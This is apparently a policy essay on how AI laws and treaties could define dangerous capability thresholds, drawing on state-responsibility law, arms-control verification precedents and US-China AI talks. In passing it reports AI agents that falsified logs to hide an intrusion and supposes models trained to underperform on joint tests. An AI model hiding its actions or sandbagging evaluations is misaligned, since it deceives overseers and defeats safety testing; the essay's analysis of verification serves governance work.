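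Article 14 separates completed breaches from continuing ones. A formal expropriation is complete when ownership passes to the state, even if the former owner suffers from it for decades, while an unlawful detention continues until the prisoner goes free. In *Papamichalopoulos*, Greece took land without formally expropriating it, about eight years before accepting the jurisdiction of the European Court of Human Rights. The Court could still hear the claim because Greece was still interfering with the owners' property.

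This distinction makes the choice of verb important in an AI law. If the law prohibits *releasing* a model with the capability, Model B's developer never breaks it, because its only release was lawful. If the law prohibits *making such a model available*, each day of unrestricted access after month 14 is part of a continuing breach. A state in continuing breach also has a continuing duty to comply, as an arbitral tribunal held in *Al-Bahloul v. Tajikistan*, which the United Nations includes in its collection of decisions on state responsibility.

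Preparing to break a rule is often not a breach. Czechoslovakia spent almost a year building works to divert the Danube, but the International Court of Justice dated the breach from the actual diversion, because Czechoslovakia could have abandoned the project until then. Training a model and preparing it for upload would similarly not break a treaty that prohibited only its release. Negotiators who wanted to stop those steps would have to prohibit them separately.

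Article 15 of the same set covers rules that define a series of acts as wrongful in aggregate, such as the prohibition of apartheid. The breach occurs once there are enough acts to meet the definition, and then dates back to the first. Model B's breach would not date back in this way as elicitation methods accumulate, because most of those methods are the work of private researchers rather than acts of the state. But the article would suit a treaty that prohibited a "systematic failure to retest". If three missed tests were enough, a state that missed tests in months 15, 18 and 21 would not be in breach until month 21, but the breach would then date back to month 15.

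### Treaty terms that change in meaning

A treaty can also come to cover more without amendment. The International Court of Justice's *Dispute regarding Navigational and Related Rights* (2009) concerned an 1858 treaty that gave Costa Rica a right to navigate Nicaragua's San Juan river "for the purposes of commerce". The Court held that this included carrying tourists, although Nicaragua argued that it covered only trade in goods. "Commerce" was a generic term in a treaty with no end date, so the Court presumed that the parties had expected its meaning to evolve. Courts already read human rights treaties this way, but the practice was less evident in general international law, according to *Case Concerning the Dispute Regarding Navigational and Related Rights* (2011), a note on the judgment.

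"Capability", "fine-tuning" and "widely available" are generic terms too. Twenty years after signing, a court might decide that "fine-tuning" includes a way of altering a model that nobody had thought of when the parties chose the word. A court would have much less room to extend a standard based on a reference actor with a budget of $100,000 and access to "methods published by 1 January 2027".

Model B doesn't depend on evolving interpretation. The phrase "any method available to the reference actor" means the same in month 14 as it did at release, and only the list of methods has grown. A drafter can therefore let the reference date move forward while keeping the treaty's terms fixed.

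Treaty terms whose meaning evolves also create a problem of notice, because a state may learn only from a later judgment that the meaning had changed before it acted. The International Law Commission accepts evolving interpretation in some cases, but says a state is responsible only for breaching an obligation that bound it when it acted. That rule does not settle when the meaning changed. A treaty could avoid the dispute by applying rulings that widen a term only to later conduct.

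### Duties of care that tighten with knowledge

Some international duties require a state to make an effort rather than achieve an outcome, and the effort required can increase over time. The main authority is *Responsibilities and Obligations of States with respect to Activities in the Area* (2011), an advisory opinion from the Seabed Disputes Chamber of the International Tribunal for the Law of the Sea. States may sponsor companies to look for minerals on the seabed beyond national waters, and must "ensure" that those companies follow the rules. The Chamber held that this is a duty of due diligence, so a sponsoring state must make its best possible efforts but is not automatically liable whenever a company breaks a rule.

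The Chamber called due diligence a "variable concept". Riskier activities require more of it, so a state must supervise mining more closely than prospecting. New scientific or technological knowledge may also make once-sufficient precautions inadequate.

A state that made sure Model B's developer matched the $100,000 team before release would have met such a duty. If the state did nothing after the cheap method appeared, it would be in breach from roughly month 14. This is fair to the state because its earlier approval remains lawful and it has to act only on what it can now know.

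The duty might begin even earlier. The Chamber held that a state must not disregard "plausible indications of potential risks" merely because the scientific evidence is insufficient. Suppose an early version of the method had raised the scores of three similar models by month 12, but nobody had tried it on Model B. A diligent state would have Model B retested at that point, before anyone had recorded 60%.

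The Chamber also used newer rules to interpret older ones. The International Seabed Authority, which regulates this mining, had required companies to use the "best technology" available for one type of mineral, and later required "best environmental practices" for another. The Chamber thought the older regulations should be interpreted in light of the newer ones unless there was a specific reason not to. If states adopted a demanding elicitation rule for hacking, a tribunal might therefore apply something similar under an older rule for biology. States that did not want this should say so in the later text.

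The International Court of Justice's advisory opinion *Obligations of States in respect of Climate Change* (July 2025) applied due diligence to climate policy. According to the American Society of International Law, the unanimous opinion requires parties to the Paris Agreement to act diligently in line with their different responsibilities and capabilities. If the same approach were applied to AI, Britain, which has AISI, would have a more demanding duty than a country with no body that can test advanced models. A country's duty would also grow as it became better at testing. However, developers could move to a country that can do very little, so a treaty would need a minimum duty for every state that hosts them, perhaps to obtain tests from another country's institute.

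### What the developer should have to do

A legislature could respond to the discovery about Model B in at least four ways:

| Response | Months 0 to 14 | After month 14 |
|---|---|---|
| Retroactive breach | The developer was breaking the law | It must stop and pay a penalty for the past |
| Duty to retest and restrict | Lawful | It must act within a reasonable time |
| Six-month grace period | Lawful | It must comply by month 20 |
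| Safe harbour for adequate testing | No penalty, because it tested properly | It keeps this protection only if it acts on the new method |

Retroactive breach gives a developer some reason to leave a wide margin below the threshold, but little reason to test. Suppose one in five models that pass an adequate test is later found to cross the threshold, and the penalty is $20 million. A developer that is confident its model would pass expects to pay $4 million whether or not it tests, so a $100,000 test saves it nothing. If a safe harbour cancels the penalty for developers that tested, testing saves it $4 million in expected penalties. EU product liability law already protects some careful producers through the development-risk defence.

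Backdating is much fairer in Model A's case, because the university's result in month 9 shows what a proper test at release would have revealed. A safe harbour would not protect Model A's developer.

The EU's code of practice (Samwald et al.) relies mainly on a duty to reassess. Developers must update their safety reports when they have reasonable grounds to believe that new developments have materially undermined their reasons for considering a model's risk acceptable. A material improvement in evaluation methods can be enough to require an update. If the risk is no longer acceptable, the developer must take appropriate measures, which may include restricting, withdrawing or recalling the model.

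The report must also list the reasonably foreseeable conditions under which its reasoning would fail. Model B's developer could list "any public method that adds ten points for less than $100,000". That would make a later dispute much simpler, because the developer would already have agreed that such a method matters. The deadline for updating the report is less clear, since the code only requires an update within "a reasonable amount of time".

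A fixed timetable is easier to enforce. According to the Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Risk Treatment* (2025), Anthropic's 2025 policy, which has since been rewritten, required full testing after a fourfold increase in effective compute (training compute adjusted for better methods) or six months of fine-tuning. But if a law required tests only every six months, a method published at a random time would go unexamined for three months on average. A better law would combine regular tests with a duty to retest when an important method appears.

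The code could also give a developer some warning. It requires developers to give enough independent evaluators free access to their most capable models, including versions with the fewest safeguards, unless the model qualifies for an exemption. A developer may not retaliate against evaluators who follow certain rules, including the developer's disclosure procedure, which can delay publication by up to 30 business days, or longer in exceptional cases.

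If such an evaluator had found the method for Model B, the developer could have spent the 20 business days that the code suggests for testing and still had ten left to restrict access. Under a standard that counts only published methods, the developer would have complied before the model was legally considered to have the capability. The developer would not have this time if the person who found the method published it without warning. A competitor might do so deliberately to force Model B off the market, although the same method could well work on the competitor's own models.

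### How long a grace period should last

The code's one fixed grace period, in Appendix 2.2, would not apply to Model B itself. A developer can skip parts of the process for a model that is at least as safe as a "safe reference model", which has usually been through a full assessment. *The EU Code of Practice*, a talk published by the research organisation FAR.AI, gives the example of a company training Opus, Sonnet and Haiku together. If the company can show that Opus is safe and gives Sonnet similar safeguards, it can rely on that work for Sonnet.

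Suppose Model B is the reference model for a smaller version, Model B Mini. If Model B loses its status because of the cheap method, the developer has six months to find another reference model for Model B Mini or complete the assessment it skipped. For Model B itself, the developer gets no such period and has the ordinary duty to reassess within a reasonable time. This distinction is sensible because nobody has yet shown that the method works on the smaller model.

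The conditions for relying on a reference model are riskier. One is that the second model scores no higher on relevant "light-weight" tests. A company that had developed both Model A and Model B could point to their equal scores on a simple test, although Model A is much easier to push over the threshold. The developer must also consider other known differences and leave a wide enough safety margin, but neither requirement helps much if the developer has not looked for this difference. Regulators should require at least one well-elicited test of each model.

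The Hand formula can help decide how long a grace period should be. In the earlier example, safeguards reduced the chance of a $1 billion attack by four percentage points. If that reduction is spread evenly over two years, each month without safeguards adds about $1.7 million in expected harm, and a six-month grace period adds $10 million. For a $100 billion attack, the same grace period adds $1 billion.

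A long period may therefore be reasonable for paperwork, but not for leaving the capability accessible. The developer could restrict the riskiest uses or limit access to verified customers within days, then use the rest of the period to test properly and appeal. If these temporary restrictions cost less than $1.7 million a month, they are worthwhile even for the smaller attack. They should end if the regulator cannot reproduce the 60% result, because some published methods will turn out not to work.

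A safe harbour would then protect the developer from penalties for the first 14 months, but give it no right to continue as before. The safe harbour also needs conditions, because otherwise a developer might run only the cheapest qualifying test. The developer should have to match the reference actor at release, keep its records and watch for new methods. It should lose the protection if it knew of a better method and didn't use it.

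### Compliance once the weights are public

If Model B is open-weight, its developer could never fully comply with a duty to restrict it, because the developer cannot control downloaded copies.

According to the International Law Commission's commentary, when a Canadian smelter sent polluted air into the United States, Canada's breach of its duty to prevent the damage lasted as long as the emissions did. The commentary adds that a breach of a duty to prevent the publication of certain information may not be a continuing one, because publication can defeat the point of the duty. Downloaded weights are more like published information, while the developer's own download page is more like the smelter because the developer can still shut it down.

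A treaty could nevertheless require a state to achieve a result, such as having no copies of prohibited models in its territory. After month 14, a state with thousands of copies of Model B on private computers would be in continuing breach with no realistic way to end it. International law excuses a state if an unforeseen event beyond its control makes performance impossible, but not if the state assumed the risk of that event. Other parties could argue that a state assumed this risk when it allowed an open release, since elicitation methods are known to improve. A state that cannot return to compliance also has less reason to honour the rest of the treaty.

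The developer and its government could still stop hosting the weights, ask other sites to remove them, and warn likely targets. For hacking, the developer could use the new method to find flaws that Model B can exploit, then help software makers fix them. Biology offers fewer quick repairs. The developer could also delay any more capable successor until it had tested that model with the new method. A law should define compliance by these steps, because the state and the developer can carry them out.

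The EU's code does this only in part. Its duty to protect a model from theft ends when the developer publishes the weights, which makes sense because there is nothing left to steal. The duty to update the safety report has no such exception, so Model B's developer would still have to reassess the model and inform the EU's AI Office. The code also lists recall as a measure for a model with unacceptable risk, but a developer can hardly recall copies that other people have already downloaded.

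Developers can preserve more options by delaying the release of the weights. Samwald and colleagues give this as an example of a safety measure, along with gradually expanding access. A 12-month delay would not have been enough for Model B, because the cheap method appeared two months after the delay would have ended. An 18-month delay would have been enough if the developer had retested the model with current methods before publishing the weights.

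## Which standard rival states could verify and accept

A government can order its own developers, but not a rival's, to hand over test records. Suppose a company in State A owns Model A, a company in State B owns Model B, both models run only on their developers' servers, and each government reports the recorded score of 30%. The states are considering a treaty that prohibits models with the capability. Each would want to know whether it could observe a breach, whether it could rebut a false charge, how much it would have to disclose, and who would gain from ambiguity in the text.

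Arms control negotiators have faced these questions before, and three of their treaties define what a weapon or factory can do partly by how a state has tested it.

### Missile defence and the meaning of "tested"

The Anti-Ballistic Missile (ABM) Treaty of 1972 limited American and Soviet defences against long-range missiles. Both countries also had anti-aircraft missiles, and each worried that the other would secretly upgrade them for the same purpose. In Article VI(a), each therefore promised not to give anti-aircraft missiles, launchers or radars "capabilities to counter strategic ballistic missiles" and "not to test them in an ABM mode".

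The promise about capabilities does not specify how much ability is too much. The promise about testing is close to the demonstrated standard, and it was the one the other side could check. But the treaty does not define "tested in an ABM mode". The United States gave its own reading in April 1972, shortly before the signing. Under that reading, a missile would count if, for example, a party flew it against a target with the trajectory of a strategic missile, while radars used for safety or measurement at a test range would be exempt.

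That exemption soon caused a dispute. In 1973 and 1974, American intelligence saw what appeared to be a radar from the Soviet SA-5 air-defence system tracking strategic missiles during test flights. The United States raised the matter in the Standing Consultative Commission, which the treaty had created for such questions. The Soviets denied testing any air-defence radar in an ABM mode and said the treaty allowed radars to be used for range safety and measurement. The tracking stopped soon afterwards. The Americans could not determine the purpose of the tracking they had seen, and in a 1978 report the State Department accepted that the Soviets would have needed much more testing to turn the SA-5 into a missile defence.

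In November 1978 the two sides agreed on a fuller definition, under which an interceptor missile counted as tested in an ABM mode if it had attempted to intercept a strategic missile, "successfully or not". An AI treaty should not copy this, because the rule would penalise a state for checking its own models. A missile-defence test helps engineers build the weapon, whereas an elicitation test may only reveal what a model could already do.

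The dispute returned in the 1990s, when the United States was developing faster interceptors against shorter-range missiles. Almost any of them would have had some ability against a strategic missile. In 1993 the Clinton administration proposed judging them by demonstrated rather than theoretical ability, while Russia wanted limits on interceptor speed. The two sides and three other former Soviet states signed a compromise in New York in September 1997. Interceptors flying at up to 3 km per second would comply if the target missiles in their tests stayed below 5 km per second and had a range of no more than 3,500 km. For faster interceptors, the parties accepted the same limits on targets but did not agree that meeting them was enough to comply, so each government had to judge its own faster systems.

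The 1997 statements never took effect, and the United States left the treaty in 2002. But they show why a state with better technology tends to prefer the demonstrated standard. Such a state can build more ability into a system than its tests reveal, which gives its rival reason to want a limit on the design.

### Counting launchers by the missiles a country has tested

SALT II, which the same two powers signed in 1979, limited launchers for missiles with several independently targetable warheads. A satellite can count silos but can't see how many warheads are on the missile inside. The treaty therefore said that if a country had flight-tested a type of missile with two or more such warheads, every missile of that type counted as a multiple-warhead missile, even if some carried only one. Under a similar rule for launchers, the Soviet Union agreed to count all its silos at two bases, Derazhnya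 and Pervomaysk, as multiple-warhead launchers, although some held single-warhead missiles.

The treaty also limited the number of warhead-release manoeuvres in a test flight, because a test with four warheads and ten release manoeuvres would have shown that the missile could carry ten. Test history could overstate what a country had deployed. According to the text, the United States had tested its Minuteman III with seven warheads but deployed it with no more than three.

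An AI treaty could apply a type rule to models built on the same parameters. If any version of Model A reached 55%, all versions would count as having the prohibited capability, so State A could not avoid the prohibition by testing one version and selling another. The rule would also catch some harmless cut-down versions. Defining a type by similar test scores would work poorly because it would group Models A and B together.

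### Factory output from test runs or from design

The Chemical Weapons Convention of 1993 comes closest to dealing with under-elicitation. Article II(10) defines a plant's production capacity as the amount of a specific chemical it could make in a year. This amount is the plant's output under conditions optimised for maximum quantity, "as demonstrated by one or more test-runs". If no such figure is available, the definition uses a theoretical calculation from the plant's design.

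Under similar wording, Model A's 30% would not count as its capacity, because its developer had not optimised the conditions, so the parties would have to use an estimate. Chemical engineers can calculate output from the size of the reactors and the yield of the process, but nobody can calculate a model's score from its design. The best substitute is experience with similar models. If those had typically gained 25 points from better elicitation, the estimate for Model A would be 55%, which is correct. The estimate for Model B would also be 55%, although a team with $100,000 can raise its score only to 40%.

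The Convention also lets any party that accuses another of a violation request a "challenge inspection" at any site in the accused state's territory. The inspected state may cover sensitive equipment, log off its computers and limit inspectors to a random selection of rooms. If the request was an abuse, the treaty's Executive Council considers whether the accuser should pay. No state requested such an inspection in the Convention's first 25 years, so this precedent is untested.

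### Why AI tests leave no comparable trace

The intelligence methods of the 1970s worked well for observing missile flight tests. Infrared satellites could detect a launch's plume, and radars could follow the warheads as they fell. The other side also recorded the telemetry, the measurements a missile radios to its engineers. SALT II therefore prohibited encrypting telemetry when this would impede verification, though the United States later accused the Soviet Union of doing it anyway. States also could not easily avoid testing, because their militaries would not rely on a missile that had never flown.

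Neither condition holds for AI. Training Model A would occupy 10,000 processors for about 145 days at the speed assumed earlier. A rival might notice this from chip purchases, construction and power use. Bringing the finished model to 50% costs about $46,000. If all that money went on computing, it would run the same 10,000 processors for about an hour, which an outside observer could not tell apart from any other hour. An attacker also doesn't need a series of trials before relying on a model, because for many hacking tasks the attack itself shows whether it works.

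Some uses of a capability leave traces in other countries. VOA mentions two recent cases involving agents built on OpenAI's models, the attack on Hugging Face and a breach of an Australian government health data portal. In the first, the agents tried to hide what they had done by falsifying logs. Such evidence appears only after the capability has been used, and it may not reveal intent, a difficulty the Americans also had with the SA-5 radar. The Straits Times' *What to expect from US-China AI safety talks* quotes the researcher Christopher LaRoche, who asks how Washington or Beijing would convince the other that a similar intrusion was not deliberate.

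### The three standards between rivals

The table applies the four questions to each standard and to a compute proxy.

| Question | Demonstrated | Reasonably elicitable | Merely possible | Compute proxy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Can a rival observe a breach? | Only by obtaining the test record or running its own test | Only by running a test with the agreed resources, or inferring the result | It can assume one, since nearly any large model qualifies | Partly, from chips, buildings and power use |
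| Can the accused rebut a false charge? | Yes, by having the test repeated | Largely, by letting a team with those resources try | No | Yes, by opening its training records |
| How much must states disclose? | Prompts, scaffold and logs | Access to the model, including fine-tuning | Everything, and it would still not be enough | Number and location of chips, and training logs |
| Who gains from ambiguity? | The state that tests least or hides its results | The accuser, if the treaty leaves the reference actor vague | The state better able to punish the other | The state with more efficient training methods |

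The merely possible standard would be the hardest for rival states to verify and accept. Both states would be in breach as soon as they signed, so each could accuse the other whenever it chose, and neither could show that it had complied.

The demonstrated standard protects the accused best but serves the accuser poorly. State B can't see a test inside State A, and if it breaks into the company's network to get the test record, it may not want to reveal how it did so. State A can also avoid a violation by never testing thoroughly, as a developer can under domestic law.

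Under the reasonably elicitable standard, states can test a false charge if the treaty specifies the reference actor in numbers. Suppose State A claims that a team with $100,000 could bring Model B over the threshold. State B can invite such a team to try. Chance could still produce a false result in either direction. On a test of 100 independent tasks with a 50% threshold, Model B, with a true rate of 40%, would pass about 3% of the time, and Model A, with a true rate of 55%, would fall short about 13% of the time. With 400 tasks, the chance of wrongly condemning Model B falls below one in 10,000, and the chance of wrongly clearing Model A falls to about 2%. These figures assume that the team finds the best method its budget allows, so a weak team could still clear Model A.

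A compute figure is the easiest to check from outside, but it is no help in distinguishing the two models, and checking it requires each state to disclose how many advanced chips it has and where it keeps them.

### What Washington and Beijing have agreed

The American and Chinese governments held their first official AI talks in Geneva in May 2024. People who attended told the Los Angeles Times that the Chinese delegation dismissed American concerns about runaway AI as academic and turned the conversation to export controls. Jake Sullivan, then US national security adviser, told the paper that Chinese officials naturally see any American proposal to limit a capability as "a trap". He is describing the other side's motives, but the suspicion has an obvious basis. A treaty might set a hacking threshold that leading American models had passed and Chinese ones had not. If it exempted existing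 models, it would lock in the American lead. If it did not, the United States would have to restrict its own best models, which it would be equally reluctant to do.

American officials are also suspicious. Daniel Remler, who led AI policy at the State Department and took part in the Geneva talks, doubts China's claims that it has little interest in the most advanced general AI. The *Los Angeles Times* reports a worry in Washington that Beijing would claim to be behind to win concessions, as many Americans believe it did over trade.

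The United States and China agreed in November 2024 to keep AI out of the command and control of nuclear weapons. That rule limits how a state uses AI, so neither side had to measure what a model could do.

Official talks then lapsed until Trump visited Beijing in May 2026, when both presidents agreed to start an intergovernmental dialogue, according to aisafetychina's *China-US launch AI dialogue. Chinese experts are cautiously optimistic*. After their September summit in Washington, both governments announced a dialogue on "risks and benefits" and a "bilateral communication channel" for incidents. ChinaTechNews' *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026) reproduces the two statements, which are almost identical except that the American one uses "SI", for "super intelligence", where the Chinese one uses "AI".

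Neither statement defines an incident. Berkowitz (2026), in *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions*, notes that it is also unclear what each side would have to tell the other. Paul Triolo, a specialist in Chinese technology policy, told VOA that a likely trigger would be an AI agent gaining unauthorised access to computers in either country. Both governments would first have to require their own companies to report serious incidents, then agree on a threshold for passing the reports on. Such an incident demonstrates a capability by accident, and the victim can often observe it, so these incidents are a natural place to begin.

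Trump and Xi held the November round in Shenzhen on the 19th. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent had said beforehand that he expected the two sides to exchange best practices for testing advanced models before release, according to The Straits Times. The day after the meeting, Trump announced that he and Xi would set up "joint guardrails". KJZZ's *Trump touts meeting with Xi and Putin but offers few results* (2026) reports that nobody gave details of what these would contain or when the two countries would negotiate them. Bessent added that both sides agreed humans should stay involved in military decisions, according to *Trump on superintelligence* (jacquesthibs, 2026).

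China's account is even less specific. Xi called for more coordination to guard against AI's safety risks and keep AI under human control, according to Global Times' *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-US relations* (2026). The two sides also agreed to draw up an action plan, but Xinhua's *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-U.S. relations* (2026) describes it as a plan for the relationship as a whole.

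A treaty that prohibits capabilities therefore looks distant. Yonhap's *Trump hails ‘super intelligence’ while calls for caution at APEC summit* reports that on the day he met Xi, Trump told other leaders that the United States opposed "any form of globalist regulation". Kyle Chan of the Brookings Institution thinks an AI arms control treaty is very unlikely for the foreseeable future. Three days before Trump and Xi met, the US Commerce Department restricted remote access to certain advanced chips, a move China opposed. That dispute would complicate even a simple duty to report training compute, because the United States would learn from China's figures how well its controls were working.

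### Chinese proposals and frameworks

China's leaders have nevertheless become more explicit about the danger. Xi called in 2026 for measures to "forestall loss of control" and for monitoring, early warning and emergency response, according to MIRI's *Promising Signals on AI Governance from China* (2026). That memo collects statements suggesting China is willing to cooperate, so it isn't a balanced sample. In November, an article in *Qiushi*, the Communist Party's theory journal, warned that AI could develop goals at odds with human expectations and threaten human survival. jacquesthibs cautions that some readers may take the article as the journal's own view, and that the article does not call for slowing down.

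A more detailed proposal comes from Liu Chong, who directs a centre for technology and strategy at the China Institutes of Contemporary International Relations, a think tank linked to the Ministry of State Security. Soon after the September summit, he argued that AI is changing too fast for anyone to draw a clear line between safe and dangerous, 최 reports in *AI 기술 패권 경쟁속 중국 '위험 공통언어 만들자 美에 제안* for the South Korean news agency Newspim. He favours a system that adjusts the response as the risk changes, rather than an abstract red line.

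Liu's position still leaves room for thresholds, because he also wants the two countries to agree on how much autonomous behaviour is dangerous, which model behaviour counts as a security incident, and when developers should slow or stop training. Several graded thresholds like these may be easier to accept than a single ban. He is firmer on disclosure, arguing that neither country should have to share its core technology or model parameters. He also thinks American companies should take the lead in publishing risk information because most of their best models are closed.

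Some Chinese researchers already use red lines. The *Frontier AI Risk Management Framework*, which the Shanghai AI Laboratory and the consultancy Concordia AI published in 2025, combines "red lines" for intolerable risks with "yellow lines" that give early warning. A model that crosses a yellow line needs stronger safeguards and further assessment. Barnett and Thiergart use the two colours in much the same way. The framework is voluntary and does not bind the Chinese government, but it would give negotiators a familiar structure.

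Researchers from both countries have also endorsed shared thresholds. In *The Singapore Consensus*, Song, Xue and colleagues (2025) write that competitors may find it in their own interest to share carefully defined risk thresholds. The paper sets out research priorities discussed by more than 100 participants from 11 countries. Contributors came from OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Tsinghua University and the Shanghai AI Laboratory, though they took part as individuals.

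Even agreeing on a common vocabulary takes time. 肖, 孙 and colleagues (2026) report in *中美人工智能发展、应用与治理* that Tsinghua and the Brookings Institution have held 14 unofficial dialogues on AI and security since October 2019, and that each has published three reports on terminology. Terms such as "fine-tuning" and "reference actor" would need similar work before a treaty could rely on them.

### Draft treaties

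Published draft agreements mostly avoid defining capability. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher and colleagues at MIRI, 2025) would prohibit training runs above 10²⁴ operations and monitor those above 10²². Models A and B each used 5 × 10²⁵, 50 times the limit, so both would be prohibited. A rival could check compliance without testing either model, but only because the draft would also place large stocks of chips under international monitoring. That is much more intrusive than anything Washington and Beijing have discussed.

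*International Agreements on AI Safety* (Scholefield, Martin and Barten, 2025) proposes a middle course. A compute threshold would determine which models need close oversight, and a network of national AI safety institutes would audit those models and could pause development if the risk was unacceptable. This design could treat Models A and B differently. It also requires each state to accept the judgment of institutes that include its rival's, and neither state could predict the result until "unacceptable" was defined.

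### Using a different test for each duty

A treaty could instead attach a separate test to each duty:

- **Notification:** each state tells the other about any model trained with more than 10²⁵ operations.
- **Consultation and retesting:** if there is published evidence that three experienced engineers with $100,000 and three months could bring a model to the threshold, the other state can request a joint test by such a team.
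- **Breach:** a state breaks the treaty if it refuses a properly requested test, or leaves a model on unrestricted sale for more than 30 days after a joint test confirms a score of at least 50%.

The table compares this package with simpler treaties.

| Treaty | State A, holding Model A | State B, holding Model B at release | State B once the cheap method is public |
|---|---|---|---|
| Demonstrated only | No breach, provided that nobody tests the model properly | No breach | Breach only after someone with access runs the new method |
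| Reasonably elicitable only | In breach from release, though neither government knows | No breach (40%) | In breach from month 14 |
| Ban above 10²⁵ operations | In breach | In breach | In breach |
| Combined package | Must notify, host a test and restrict the model after it scores 55% | Must notify and may have to host a test, which clears the model | Must host a second test and restrict the model after it scores 60% |

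Under the combined package, State B might point out that a published scaffold has raised the scores of several models similar to Model A. State A has to host the test, and the team records 55%. State A has not broken the treaty, because it didn't know of the capability and still has 30 days to act. If State A then makes the same request about Model B and the team records 40%, State B has rebutted the suspicion without having to prove that no method could do better.

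The main advantage is that both states can see a breach. State B knows whether State A has refused a test, even though it can't observe what Model A could do under better elicitation. After a positive result, State B can check whether the model is still on public sale by trying to buy access. It still wouldn't be able to see a secret military version.

The graded duties also resemble what Liu describes, since suspicion leads to talks and tests before an accusation. Rival states may find the package easier to accept before anyone has run the tests, when neither side knows whose model will fail. But a state with more advanced models would expect them to fail more often.

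The duty to notify would miss dangerous models trained with less compute, so it should also cover any model that performs about as well as one already notified. Either state could request tests to harass its rival or study the rival's technology. The treaty could limit each state to a few requests a year and, as under the Chemical Weapons Convention, make it pay for abusive ones.

The joint team should also use only published methods. Otherwise State B might have to choose between revealing a secret technique that brings Model A to 60% and withholding it so that its own hackers can keep using it. The restriction means the team's tests won't cover secret methods, but a state is unlikely to reveal those under any treaty.

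A stricter package would require a state to restrict its model as soon as its rival made a request, which would give more protection during the three months a test might take. But State A could then force Model B off the market by raising a false suspicion, so negotiators should reserve this rule for cases with strong evidence, such as a confirmed attack.

### Whether any standard works without deeper access

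A sceptic would say that none of these arrangements is acceptable, because a state could easily cheat. State A could submit a weakened copy of Model A for the joint test, train the model to underperform, or not declare its most dangerous model. To rule these out, State B would need inspectors in State A's data centres, with access to the parameters and to records of processor activity. State A would fear that this access would let State B steal the model. A state that can't verify compliance may also suspect cheating where there is none, which could leave both countries worse off than without a treaty.

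Technical measures address part of this. At notification, State A could supply a cryptographic fingerprint of the model's parameters, a short code that reveals nothing about them but changes if they do. The joint team could then confirm that it was testing the declared model. Song and colleagues call for secure testing facilities that protect intellectual property and prevent theft. Neither measure would reveal an undeclared model or show that the declared one was performing as well as it could, so the sceptic is right about deliberate concealment.

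But Model A's developer ran a weak test without concealing anything, and neither government knew what the model could do. A joint test would correct that mistake, which matters as much to State A as to State B if the likely attackers are criminals or terrorists who could use the model against either country.

States can also test without anyone's agreement. The British and American institutes published their assessment of Kimi K3 without any treaty with China, and a foreign government can fine-tune any open-weight model as thoroughly as it likes. This favors the United States, because many leading Chinese models are open-weight and most of the best American ones are closed. The United States could therefore learn a good deal about Chinese models while revealing little about its own, which helps explain Liu's demand that American companies disclose first.

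The same imbalance affects the official talks. In *Renewed US-China AI dialogue serves US security interests*, Chow (2026) reports that former American officials value the dialogue partly for insight into Beijing's advances and vulnerabilities, and Chinese officials can read that report too. Triolo thinks that how long the incident channel lasts will depend on how well it protects sensitive information.

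The United States and China could begin reciprocal testing by running hacking tasks on models their companies already sell, using ordinary paid access and an agreed token budget. Neither side would hand over parameters or discuss how to make a weapon. Each government could contribute half the tasks and keep its half sealed until the test began, so the other could not prepare its model for them. Both would then run the full set on both countries' models and compare results. If the two teams recorded very different scores for the same model, they would have to find out why, and could do so before either government had to accuse the other of a breach.
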